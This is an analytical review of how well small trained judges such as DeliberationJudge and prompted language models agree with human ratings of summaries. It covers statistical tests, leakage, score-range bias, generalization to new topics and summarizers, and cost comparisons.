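DeliberationBank doesn't suit this test, because each annotator graded only one summary. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that doesn't need the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one label per item with the judge's. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, the replacement lowers Krippendorff's alpha by less than a set margin. By default, the margin is a tenth of the gap between that sample's human alpha and 1, so a human alpha of 0.30 gives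 a margin of 0.07.

In simulations with 100 items, this test accepted 88% of judges that were more accurate than the annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. The results were similar on a set of images with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

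DeliberationBank has six ratings per summary, which is enough for this version. The main obstacle is that its annotators are supposed to disagree about representativeness. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different views, a judge that followed only the larger group usually passed. They suggest testing each group separately, but this requires three labels per item from every group, and six annotators will often include fewer than three people with a minority view. They also advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1. Zhu and colleagues would therefore first have to calculate their annotators' alpha.

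### Giving the same score twice

It is tempting to take a trained judge's perfect repeatability as a sign of quality. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, shows why it isn't one. Two prompted judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers:

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
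| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| 95% interval for the correlation | 0.145 to 0.405 | 0.178 to 0.491 |
| Average score relative to people's | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

The more consistent judge agreed less with people, although the intervals overlap too much to conclude that it was worse. Noisy human labels can't explain the low correlations, because the nine annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. The judges were small, older models scoring answers by GPT-2, a much weaker model, so the correlations are weak evidence about current judges or about scoring summaries. Still, consistency alone doesn't show that any judge is informative, since a program that gave every summary a 3 would be perfectly consistent.

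Running a trained judge again on the same input tests nothing. Retraining it with different random seeds is more informative, because two equally good training runs may score the same summary differently or rank the summarizers differently. Small changes to the input, such as rewording an opinion without changing its meaning, would test whether the judge responds to the meaning or the wording.

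## Does a small trained judge agree with people better than a large prompted model?

A small trained judge sometimes agrees with people better than a large prompted model does. DeliberationJudge matches its annotators' scores much better than the prompted models tested against it. But on summaries of medical records, prompted models agree with physicians better than smaller trained models do. The results seem to depend mainly on what the raters were asked. A prompted model can apply a written standard and check a summary against its source, but it predicts poorly how members of the public will rate a summary on personal grounds.

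### DeliberationJudge against prompted models

Zhu and colleagues report an overall correlation with human labels of about 0.48 for DeliberationJudge and about 0.20 for the runner-up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their results by dimension show a smaller gap. The table gives Spearman correlations, with a simple average in the last column:

| Judge | Representativeness | Informativeness | Neutrality | Policy approval | Average |
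|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeliberationJudge | 0.470 | 0.444 | 0.492 | 0.381 | 0.447 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five examples in the prompt | 0.309 | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.307 | 0.266 |
| GPT-5, five examples | 0.372 | 0.131 | 0.205 | 0.269 | 0.244 |
| GPT-5-mini, three examples | 0.347 | 0.095 | 0.221 | 0.293 | 0.239 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the training set | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

DeliberationJudge's four correlations average 0.447, not 0.48. Pooling the four dimensions might explain the higher figure, because a pooled correlation also rises when a judge learns that some dimensions usually receive higher marks than others. With five examples, Claude averages 0.266, so DeliberationJudge's average is about 1.7 times as high, not 2.4 times.

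DeliberationJudge's lead also varies by dimension. Its correlation is higher than the best prompted result on each dimension, by 0.27 on informativeness and 0.21 on neutrality, but by only 0.10 on representativeness and 0.07 on policy approval. With 900 test annotations, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.03, so the lead on policy approval could be due to chance.

In the same paper, prompted models given no examples reach 0.30 to 0.35 on representativeness and policy approval. Their overall figure is lower, at 0.20, because it averages in the dimensions on which they did worse.

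A bigger problem is that the researchers tested the two kinds of judge differently. The prompted models did what the annotators had done, rating one summary and then comparing it with another, and the researchers calculated a separate correlation for each task. They tested DeliberationJudge on a version of the test set that had been split into single summaries, so half of its 1,800 test labels come from comparisons. The extra noise in those labels could have lowered its correlation, but training on labels made the same way could have raised it. Zhu and colleagues do not say which version of the test set they used for the models with examples in their prompts.

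Prompted models may have come closest on the comparison task, where their correlation on informativeness reached about 0.37, roughly twice their best result in the table. The researchers do not report a matching figure for DeliberationJudge. They could compute one from their test set by subtracting its score for one summary from its score for the other and correlating the difference with the annotator's preference.

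Coarse scoring may also lower the prompted models' correlations. These models give whole marks from 1 to 5, while DeliberationJudge gives decimals. If a model used only two marks, each half the time, the lost detail would lower its correlation by about a fifth. Correcting for a loss of that size would raise Claude's average from 0.27 to about 0.33, still well below 0.447.

DeliberationJudge's lead therefore looks real on this test set, but it isn't evidence that training generally beats prompting. The six other models Zhu and colleagues trained on the same labels, including GPT-4.1, all did worse on average than every model prompted with examples, though the best of the six nearly matched the worst of the prompted models. The case for training rests on a single encoder, tested on summaries that were almost certainly in its training data.

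### Summaries of medical records

The strongest results for prompted judges come from medicine. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied 200 summaries of patients' earlier visits, written by language models for the doctor at the next appointment. Seven physicians used a detailed rubric to score the summaries on nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organization. The researchers used 160 summaries to develop the judges and 40 to test them. For each test summary, they compared the median score from seven runs of the judge with the physicians' median.

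Their main measure was the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement. The version they used ignores a constant gap between judge and physicians, whereas Krippendorff's alpha counts it as disagreement:

| Judge | Trained on physicians' scores? | Intraclass correlation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, five examples | No | 0.818 | 0.677 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 0.762 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.730 | 0.574 |
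| Mixtral 8x22B | No | 0.733 | 0.429 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Yes | 0.746 | 0.459 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | No | 0.332 | 0.151 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Yes | 0.560 | 0.350 |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, agreed most closely with the physicians. When Croxford and colleagues substituted it for one of the seven physicians, agreement within the group did not change significantly. Training greatly improved the small Llama model's agreement with the physicians, but it remained far below o3-mini's.

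The training was limited. Teaching Llama to reproduce the physicians' scores raised its intraclass correlation only from 0.332 to 0.356. Most of the improvement came after a further stage, in which the model learned to prefer the physicians' median scores to the same scores raised by a point. This stage was meant to make Llama stricter, but its typical score rose from two points below the physicians' to level with them, so it is unclear why the stage worked. Mixtral may have barely trained, because its learning rate when learning the physicians' scores was a thousandth of Llama's. The researchers could try only a few settings because each run took a day or more.

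The test was also small, with all the scores coming from only 40 summaries. The published interval for o3-mini, 0.772 to 0.854, is about as wide as one would expect from 300 independent scores. The researchers seem to have counted each attribute separately, which understates the uncertainty. Pooling the attributes can also inflate agreement.

In these results, training on scores for 160 summaries was not enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to match o3-mini. This is weaker evidence about a judge like DeliberationJudge, because both models trained here wrote their scores as text and neither had thousands of labelled summaries.

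OmniScore is closer to DeliberationJudge in design, and it also did worse than a prompted model on summaries. Alam and colleagues compared their encoders with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. The best encoder's average error was 0.22 to 0.49 points lower than Gemini's on the five-point scale for headlines, paraphrases, translations and answers to questions. On summaries, the encoder's error was 1.09 points, compared with 0.91 for Gemini.

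The encoder probably lost on summaries because GPT-4.1 gave them low marks in the training data. Its limit of about 1,000 tokens, too short for whole articles, is a less likely cause. The Ettin encoders accept about 8,000 tokens, and the one with 150 million parameters did slightly worse on summaries, with an error of 1.13. The result is therefore a reason to be careful with synthetic labels, and it doesn't show how an encoder trained on human ratings of the same summaries would have done.

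### Checking a summary against its source

Some judgements, such as whether a summary contains a claim that its source doesn't support, depend less on the rater because the answer is in the text. The evidence so far shows almost no difference between small and large judges on these, though one might expect a large model to do better.

Li and colleagues tested three judges on 400 summaries from HaluEval, a benchmark of texts with and without unsupported claims. JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and its probability without writing any text, matched 69.8% of the labels, compared with 69.3% for GPT-5.4 and 69.0% for GPT-4.1 mini. The 95% interval for the difference between JEV and GPT-5.4 runs from 3 points in GPT-5.4's favour to 4 points in JEV's.

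Errors in the benchmark's own labels may partly explain the tie. Li and colleagues found many errors when they rechecked a sample of HaluEval's question-answering labels. Of 26 answers that both JEV and the much stronger GPT-6 appeared to have judged wrongly, 24 had labels that the evidence didn't support. With corrected labels, JEV's accuracy on the sample of 240 answers was 95.8% and GPT-6's was 98.3%. If the summary labels are similarly unreliable, they could keep all three judges' scores near 70% and hide differences between them.

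JEV also follows written instructions, so this comparison was between prompted judges with different prices. It doesn't show whether a judge trained on human ratings would have performed as well.

Judges agree with people much more often when they have the source text. On 200 general responses with no source text, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 matched only 53.5%, 54.0% and 56.0% of human labels, close to guessing. Yet they gave their verdicts an average probability of 0.91 to 0.96. The two sets of texts differ in other ways, so the missing source may not explain the whole drop.

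In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, prompted judges and crowd raters reached the same overall verdict, that human-written summaries usually beat those of every model. The human-written summaries had win rates of 66 to 90% with crowd raters and 70 to 95% with the prompted judges. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 to rank the same kinds of summaries as people did, and excluded each model's judgement of its own work.

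The judges also agreed well with people on individual sources. Given two summaries of the same source, each judge chose the one most raters chose in 71.5 to 84.2% of cases, depending on the judge and the dimension. Kendall's τ between the judges' rankings and the human rankings was 0.61 to 0.78. These figures are not comparable with DeliberationJudge's 0.48, which is a different statistic calculated against single annotators rather than the combined judgement of three.

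### What must a judge learn from labels?

Human labels can teach a judge how people use the scale and what they value in a summary. Only learning what people value can explain DeliberationJudge's lead, because how high or low a judge scores overall doesn't affect its rank correlation.

How a judge uses the scale affects measures such as alpha and average error. In the medical study, Mixtral and GPT-4o had almost the same intraclass correlation before training, but Mixtral typically scored a point higher than the physicians, and its alpha was much lower. Mixtral still typically scored a point too high after training, which is supposed to correct this kind of error. Subtracting a point from every score would have been a simpler fix.

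What people value is harder to put into a prompt. For example, prompted judges agreed with people best on informativeness in Liu and colleagues' study, by either measure, but did worst on it in the DeliberationBank table. Both groups of raters were asked about informativeness, but they were doing very different jobs.

Liu and colleagues' raters could check each summary against the source to see what it had left out. They also had to pass a test of agreement with experts, which only 167 of 787 candidates did. DeliberationBank's annotators didn't have the opinions being summarized, so their informativeness scores reflect how useful the summary seemed to them. A trained judge can learn what tends to create that impression, which a prompted model can't look up in the text.

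The same explanation fits representativeness, where GPT-5 came closest to DeliberationJudge. The judge receives the annotator's opinion and can look for it in the summary. Policy approval may also depend partly on whether people see their own view reflected in the summary.

However, leakage would produce a similar pattern. If DeliberationJudge had memorized which summaries tend to get high marks, this would help most on informativeness and neutrality, which depend more on the summary than on the reader. Its leads are largest on those two dimensions.

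People can be swayed by presentation, and a judge trained on their preferences can learn the same bias. Li and colleagues tested Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, on pairs of chatbot answers. It chose the better answer 87.3% of the time when both were written in the same style, but only 70.6% when the worse one was more elaborate. GPT-6's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. The test didn't include summaries, but a judge trained on readers' ratings of summaries could also learn to reward polish.

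### The effect of the score range

A prompted judge's agreement with people can also change with the numbers it is allowed to use. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked models to score the coherence of SummEval's summaries on four versions of a five-point scale. Moving from 1–5 to 2–6 only adds a point to every mark, so it shouldn't affect how a judge ranks the summaries. In practice, the Spearman correlations with human ratings changed considerably:

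| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

The larger Qwen model's correlation fell by a third when the scale changed from 1–5 to 2–6. No range was best for all three models, so an evaluator can't avoid the problem by adopting a standard range.

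The cause seems to be a preference for particular numbers. On the 2–6 scale, the Llama models gave a large share of summaries a 4, while the smaller Qwen models favoured 2. Because models from the same family had similar habits, Fujinuma used a small model to correct a larger one. This method, contrastive decoding, gives each possible mark the value

log p(large model) − λ log p(small model)

and picks the mark with the highest value. If both models overuse a mark, the subtraction reduces its advantage. The weight λ has to be tuned, which Fujinuma did using a tenth of the articles. On the 2–6 scale, this raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's correlation from 0.313 to 0.426. Averaged over the four scales, it rose from 0.392 to 0.438.

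DeliberationJudge avoids this problem because its output range is fixed. But Fujinuma tested no model above 14 billion parameters, and the bias towards one mark weakened as the Qwen models got larger. Frontier models may be much less sensitive to the range, so these results justify testing a prompted judge on several ranges but not rejecting prompted judges in general.

### Which current models have been compared?

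GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest prompted model that these studies compared with a judge trained on human ratings of summaries. The medical study used o3-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are older. Alam and colleagues tested newer Gemini models, but compared them with encoders trained on GPT-4.1's labels.

Liu and colleagues used more recent models in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* but included no trained judge. Li and colleagues compared GPT-6 with two trained reward models on general preferences but did not run GPT-6 on the HaluEval summaries. So none of these studies shows whether GPT-6, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would agree with DeliberationBank's annotators better than DeliberationJudge does.

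Researchers could answer this question with fairly little work by having each new model rate the summaries in the 900 test annotations and retraining DeliberationJudge on a grouped split. They could also give the prompted models several hundred labelled examples, which would better test whether a large model can learn the annotators' standard without training. Zhu and colleagues tried only three and five examples, and the extra two changed each model's average correlation by 0.02 or less.

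## Does the judge still work on new topics and newer summarizers?

DeliberationJudge was trained on summaries of ten questions by five summarizers. Later users will want to score summaries on other questions, by summarizers built after people labeled the training data. A judge may remain accurate under one of these changes but not the other. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) call a change in the questions or source texts "prompt shift" and a change in the model that writes the judged texts "response shift".

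### DeliberationJudge on two new topics

Zhu and colleagues tested new topics in an appendix. They repeated their whole procedure for two more questions, one on banning cellphones during school hours and one on flexible working, with 100 new opinions and 100 annotators for each. The table gives Spearman correlations with human labels for DeliberationJudge and for GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the same training set:

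| Dimension | DeliberationJudge, training topics | DeliberationJudge, new topics | GPT-4.1, training topics | GPT-4.1, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Informativeness | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.004 |
| Neutrality | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Policy approval | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

With 200 annotators, each correlation on the new topics has a standard error of about 0.07, so its 95% interval extends roughly 0.14 either side. DeliberationJudge's true correlation for informativeness could easily be zero. The drop on policy approval is about two standard errors and the other three drops are much larger, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall decline. But these intervals only account for variation between annotators on the same two questions, and two questions are too few to show how much the judge's performance varies from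 topic to topic.

Zhu and colleagues take GPT-4.1's decline as a sign that even a highly capable model can't apply what it learned to new topics. The decline is weak evidence for this, because GPT-4.1 had learned little to begin with. Three of its four correlations started at 0.18 or less, so a fall was hard to measure with an error of 0.07.

DeliberationJudge's decline may be partly due to leakage rather than the change of topic. Leakage may have raised its original correlations, while the summaries on cellphones and flexible working were not in its training data. The largest falls were on informativeness and neutrality, where memorized scores would help most. A grouped split on the original ten topics would separate the two causes. If the judge's average correlation there dropped from about 0.45 to 0.20, leakage would explain most of the decline, and changing the topic would lower the correlation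 little further. If it stayed near 0.45, the decline would be due to the new topics.

DeliberationJudge's average correlation on the two new topics, cellphones and flexible working, is only 0.16. Zhu and colleagues don't report how an untrained, prompted judge does on them, which is the comparison a user would most need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 averaged about 0.25 on the original topics without fine-tuning, so there is no obvious reason they would do worse on new ones. If they did about as well there, they would beat DeliberationJudge. The researchers could check this with the 200 human annotations they already have.

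The published ranking of summarizers uses only the ten training topics, so this problem doesn't directly affect it. But it does affect a city government that wants to score summaries of a consultation on a new topic, such as parking. Until someone runs the missing comparison, a prompted judge is the safer choice for a new topic.

### Summarizers missing from the training data

The published ranking depends on how well the judge scores unfamiliar summarizers, because 13 of the 18 are missing from its training data. All of those 13 except Grok-4 come from the same developers as the five that people graded. Models from the same developer may write in similar ways, which would help the judge, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it on a summarizer missing from its training data. A summarizer released a year or two later could differ much more from the five that people graded.

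The closest experiment on summaries is by LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a reward model built on DeBERTaV3-large and trained partly on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries, then machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German. The model picked the summary that people preferred 72.3% of the time in English, 70.3% with translated posts, 65.7% with translated summaries and 64.4% with both translated.

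Changing the summaries therefore did more than three times as much damage as changing the posts. One reason may be that the judge mostly scored each summary on its own qualities and made little use of the post. When the researchers replaced words in the posts at random, accuracy fell less than they expected, even when the posts had become complete nonsense.

Translation is a crude stand-in for a newer summarizer, which would still write in English. It also leaves the subject of each post unchanged, so the small loss on translated posts doesn't contradict DeliberationJudge's large loss on new topics. The other judge was also trained on Reddit posts, which cover many situations, whereas DeliberationJudge's 3,600 training examples cover only ten questions. Adding labels on those ten questions might improve its performance on new topics less than adding the same number spread over fifty.

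### How quickly does a trained judge go out of date?

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated the arrival of newer models by dividing models into a weak group, which included Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, and a strong group, which included Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B. The weak models answered 17 to 26% of olympiad-style mathematics problems correctly, and the strong models answered 42 to 50%. Because the strong models were also generally newer, the weak group represented the models available when a judge is trained, and the strong group represented those released afterwards.

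For each problem, the researchers paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and a judge had to pick the correct one. The judge saw each pair in both orders and scored a point only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The researchers trained judges from three language models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. One training method had the judge imitate GPT-4o's explanations when these led to the right verdict. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trained it to make those explanations more likely than ones that led to the wrong verdict. A third combined the two. The researchers repeated the experiment with two of the three models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics.

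The table averages their published accuracies over models and training methods, for questions that were not in the training data:

| Judge | Mathematics, older answers | Mathematics, newer answers | MMLU-Pro, older answers | MMLU-Pro, newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained as a judge | 35.1% | 31.6% | 32.3% | 31.0% |
| Trained on older answers | 54.5% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% |
| Trained on newer answers | 53.4% | 55.0% | 46.5% | 47.5% |

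Singh and colleagues measure what they call future-proofing by comparing the accuracies in the second row. In mathematics, judges trained on older answers were 3.6 points less accurate on newer ones, and accuracy fell for every model and training method. They conclude that trained judges don't generalize to stronger models. But the untrained models' accuracy also fell by 3.5 points on the newer answers, so most of the decline seems to come from those answers being harder to judge, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

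A fairer measure of ageing, called the refresh advantage, compares a judge trained on older answers with one trained on newer answers, testing both on the same newer answers. Training on newer answers raised accuracy by 4.1 points in mathematics and 2.7 on MMLU-Pro, a real but modest gain. On newer answers, the old judges still achieved more than four-fifths of the refreshed judges' improvement over untrained models.

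The refreshed judges scored older models' answers about as accurately as the old judges did. They were 1.1 points less accurate in mathematics and 0.7 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro. A benchmark could therefore keep its scores comparable by using the refreshed judge for every model.

New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than newer answers did. Singh and colleagues tested judges on new answers to both training-set questions and unfamiliar ones. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar questions was 4.9 points lower in mathematics and 2.8 points lower on MMLU-Pro. In this case the untrained models support the researchers' interpretation, because their accuracy differed by less than a point. The largest drop, from 81.3% to 71.1%, was for the 24-billion-parameter judge trained with the combined method. A judge trained on a question may have memorized the answer, much as DeliberationJudge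 may have memorized a summary.

The researchers also tried updating old judges by training them further on newer answers, but only for mathematics with DPO. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on newer answers to unfamiliar questions was 51.4% for the old judges, 52.7% for the updated ones and 56.6% for those trained from scratch on newer answers. The researchers report that updating almost removed the advantage of retraining from scratch for two of the three models, but their table of accuracies doesn't support this. The update was only a third as long as the original training, so a longer one might have worked better.

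### Would a judge of summaries age in the same way?

These percentages don't apply directly to summaries, because each pair had one correct answer, whereas people often disagree about which of two summaries is better. The judges were also far larger than DeliberationJudge and wrote out their reasoning. A small encoder that relies more on surface features could lose accuracy faster as writing styles change. On the other hand, a newer summarizer's output may differ less from an older one's than a strong mathematical proof differs from a weak one.

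Singh and colleagues' test would also miss the kind of error that matters most for a benchmark, a bias toward one model's style. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a judge that overrated that model's style could still choose correctly every time. The same judge would rank that model too high when comparing summarizers. The results could therefore look reassuring even if the judge ranked newer models badly.

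The relative importance of the two changes does seem likely to carry over. Unfamiliar questions hurt their judges more than outdated training answers did, and DeliberationJudge's only test outside its training data also suggests that new topics are a serious weakness. LeVine and colleagues found the opposite, but the posts they tested had changed in language, not subject.

### Is a trained judge limited to one job?

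In 2024 the evidence looked discouraging. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters on one another's test sets in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. Each judge did well on its own test set. Prometheus's scores, for example, had a correlation of 0.86 with the labels in its set, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4's. But Prometheus had learned to grade single answers, and when the researchers asked it to choose between two answers on another judge's test set, it was right only 25% of the time. Grading the two answers separately and comparing the grades raised this to 54%, still far below GPT-4's 84%.

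The judges also did not adapt to new criteria. On summaries that might contain unsupported claims, Prometheus was right 45% of the time and another judge, Auto-J, 53%, compared with 72% for GPT-4. Rewriting the judges' instructions to ask about unsupported claims made almost no difference. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned these models into classifiers for a single task, and that they could not serve as a general replacement for GPT-4.

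To support this explanation, they trained DeBERTaV3-large and a language model about 20 times its size on the same labels. The two did almost equally well on three of the four test sets, and their verdicts resembled each other's much more than GPT-4's. (The successful training of DeBERTaV3-large is another reason to suspect that something went wrong when Zhu and colleagues trained it.)

Later work suggests a narrower conclusion, that a trained judge can handle new material if its job stays the same. The encoder in *BERT-as-a-Judge* always decides whether an answer matches a reference. Its training data covered seven of the study's 15 benchmarks. On those seven, its accuracy averaged 95.7%, compared with 94.4% for a prompted Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, more than 50 times the encoder's size. On the other eight, the encoder still came close, averaging 92.8% to Gemma's 93.7%. JudgeLM,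 one of the judges that Huang and colleagues had tested, was trained for a different job, rating the quality of answers, and even its largest version averaged only 59% across the 15 benchmarks.

The encoder was also about as accurate on answers from models left out of its training data. The researchers removed four model families from that data, retrained the encoder and tested it on answers from those families. Average accuracy changed by less than a point on each of three kinds of task. The removed families were from the same period as the rest, though, so this did not test the encoder on newer models.

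Accuracy fell further when the format changed. An encoder trained on answers that ended in a fixed phrase was 7.3 points less accurate on free-form answers to questions about a passage than one trained on free-form answers. The reverse mismatch lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points. People who collect labels for summaries could therefore include bullet points, headings and plain paragraphs, even if current summarizers mostly use one of these formats.

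Alam and colleagues report an even better result for OmniScore on PropXplain, an outside dataset of explanations for why a text received a particular label. The average error was 0.30 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.78 on OmniScore's own test set, and 96% of scores were within a point of the correct one, compared with 74%. It would be surprising if the judge really worked better on unfamiliar data, and the difference could arise because the correct scores in PropXplain vary less. For example, if 80% of the explanations deserved a 5 and the rest a 4, a program that always answered 5 would have an average error of 0.2 and would always be within a point. Alam and colleagues report neither a correlation nor a baseline of this kind for PropXplain, so the test doesn't show whether OmniScore can tell good explanations from bad ones.

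### Keeping a judge up to date

Judges that perform about equally well on familiar data can differ on new data. Lin and colleagues trained two judges on the same human preferences. One was an ordinary reward model, and the other was a text-writing model trained with DPO, whose word probabilities can also serve as scores. On data like their training data, the two were nearly tied, with the reward model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the reward model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and its average lead across the five tests with unfamiliar data was 3 percentage points.

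Researchers should look for such differences before anyone uses the judge, by holding out whole questions and whole summarizers. With DeliberationBank's labels, they could train a judge on nine questions and four summarizers, then test it on the fifth summarizer's summaries for the tenth question. There are 50 such combinations, each with 3,240 annotations for training and 90 for testing. Across all 50, each annotation would be used for testing once, with a judge trained on neither its question nor its summarizer. The researchers would have to drop training comparisons that involve a held-out summary. Holding out only questions, and then only summarizers, would show how much each change lowers the judge's performance.

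Correlation alone can miss a bias for or against an unfamiliar style, so the researchers should also compare the judge's average score with the human average for each held-out summarizer. With 900 annotations per summarizer and a standard deviation of about one point, the human average would have a standard error of about 0.03 points, which is small enough to reveal a bias of 0.1 points.

After deployment, the judge needs fresh human labels for any new topic, and for a new summarizer if its developer or format is missing from the training data. About 200 annotations would be enough to detect a drop in correlation from 0.45 to 0.25, but detecting a drop of 0.05 would take about 1,500. Some of the annotators should also regrade older summaries, so that a change in people's standards isn't mistaken for a change in the judge's accuracy. A prompted judge should score the same items. If it agrees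 with people better than the trained judge does, it should replace the trained judge for that topic or summarizer until there are enough labels for retraining.

Between rounds of labelling, changes in the judge's inputs and scores can give a warning. LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar pairs of summaries from the judge's two raw scores, s₁ and s₂, using

energy = −log(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

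A high energy means that both scores are low, which they treat as a sign that the pair is unlike the training data. When a familiar pair was compared with one whose summaries had been translated, the translated pair had the higher energy 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. With translated posts, the figure was only 63%. Energy is therefore a poor signal for single pairs, but averaging over many pairs makes it much clearer. If energy is roughly normally distributed, 73% corresponds to a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations, which would stand out in a batch of 50 pairs. A real newer summarizer would probably cause a smaller shift than translation did. A batch of bad summaries would also have high energy, so an unusual batch is a reason to collect labels, not evidence that the judge is wrong.

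If the new labels confirm that the judge no longer works well, retraining it from scratch looks better than a short update, based on Singh and colleagues' accuracies. They did not try training on old and new examples together, but this is the obvious approach for a small encoder because it keeps the old topics in the training data.

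## How much does it save, and when should a larger model take over?

A small trained judge costs very little to run, but the human labels needed to train it are expensive. Whether it saves money depends on how many scores an evaluator needs and how much the alternative costs per score. An evaluator can also use a cascade, in which the small judge scores the clear cases and a larger model scores the doubtful ones.

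### Time and price per score

DeliberationJudge takes about 0.03 seconds to score a summary against one opinion, while most of the prompted judges that Zhu and colleagues timed take more than 8 seconds. For a summary of 300 opinions, that is about 9 seconds compared with more than 40 minutes. Only Qwen3-0.6B came close to DeliberationJudge's speed, and it agreed poorly with people. Zhu and colleagues don't say what hardware DeliberationJudge ran on, or how much of the 8 seconds was network delay.

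Alam and colleagues report that their DeBERTa-v3 encoder took 4.45 seconds to process 1,000 texts, which makes it about seven times as fast per text as DeliberationJudge. However, it accepts only 512 tokens, compared with DeliberationJudge's 4,096, so shorter inputs may explain part of the difference. Using the rental rate for an Nvidia H100 processor, the researchers calculated that their encoders cost $0.01 to $0.03 per 1,000 texts, compared with $0.35 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The encoder prices look high, because if an H100 costs $3 an hour, 4.45 seconds of its time costs less than half a cent.

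In the JEV study, Li and colleagues timed each hosted judge on the same 120 judgements. Their times include network delay and retries, and their fees include any hidden reasoning the provider charges for. GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, cost $12.18 per 1,000 judgements, while JEV cost $0.044. JEV's provider charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so the average prompt must have been about 1,050 tokens.

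The table applies these measurements to DeliberationBank's 696,600 scorings, run one after another:

| Judge | Measured by | Time per item | Price per 1,000 | Total time | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeliberationJudge | Zhu and colleagues | 0.03 s | not given | 5.8 hours | not given |
| Most prompted judges | Zhu and colleagues | over 8 s | not given | over 64.5 days | not given |
| OmniScore, DeBERTa-v3 | Alam and colleagues | 0.004 s | $0.01 | 52 minutes | $7 |
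| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Alam and colleagues | 0.31 s | $0.35 | 2.5 days | $244 |
| JEV | Li and colleagues | 0.15 s | $0.044 | 29 hours | $31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Li and colleagues | 1.89 s | $12.18 | 15 days | $8,486 |

The dollar totals are only illustrative, because the prompts in these studies differ in length from DeliberationBank's and because GPT-6 returned one verdict per call in the JEV study, whereas DeliberationBank requires four scores. For DeliberationJudge, 5.8 hours on an H100 at $3 an hour would cost about $17, so $7 is at least the right order of magnitude.

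The difference in time matters less than it seems, because an evaluator who sends 100 calls at once can cut 64.5 days to 15.5 hours, if the provider allows that many. Running calls in parallel doesn't reduce the bill.

### When do the labels pay for themselves?

A trained judge has a fixed cost F for labels and training, and a small cost c for each score. A prompted judge has almost no fixed cost but a higher price p per score. The trained judge becomes cheaper once the number of scores exceeds

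N = F / (p − c)

Zhu and colleagues recruited annotators through Prolific, an online platform, and say that they paid fair market rates, but do not give the amount. Suppose each of the 4,500 annotations cost $2, which is $12 an hour if one takes ten minutes. The labels then cost $9,000. Training adds little, since even ten hours on a rented H100 would cost about $30. With c at $0.01 per 1,000 scores, the break-even points are:

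| Prompted judge | Price per 1,000 | Break-even number of scores | Equivalent number of summarizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | 740,000 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.09 | 1.5 million | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.35 | 26.5 million | 684 |

The last column converts the break-even point to a number of summarizers, each of which needs 38,700 scorings. With 18 summarizers, DeliberationBank falls just short of the break-even point against GPT-6 and far short of it against Gemini. GPT-5.6 Sol also belongs in the comparison because the most expensive judge is not always the right baseline. It was 1.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 on the JEV study's public benchmarks, at half the fee.

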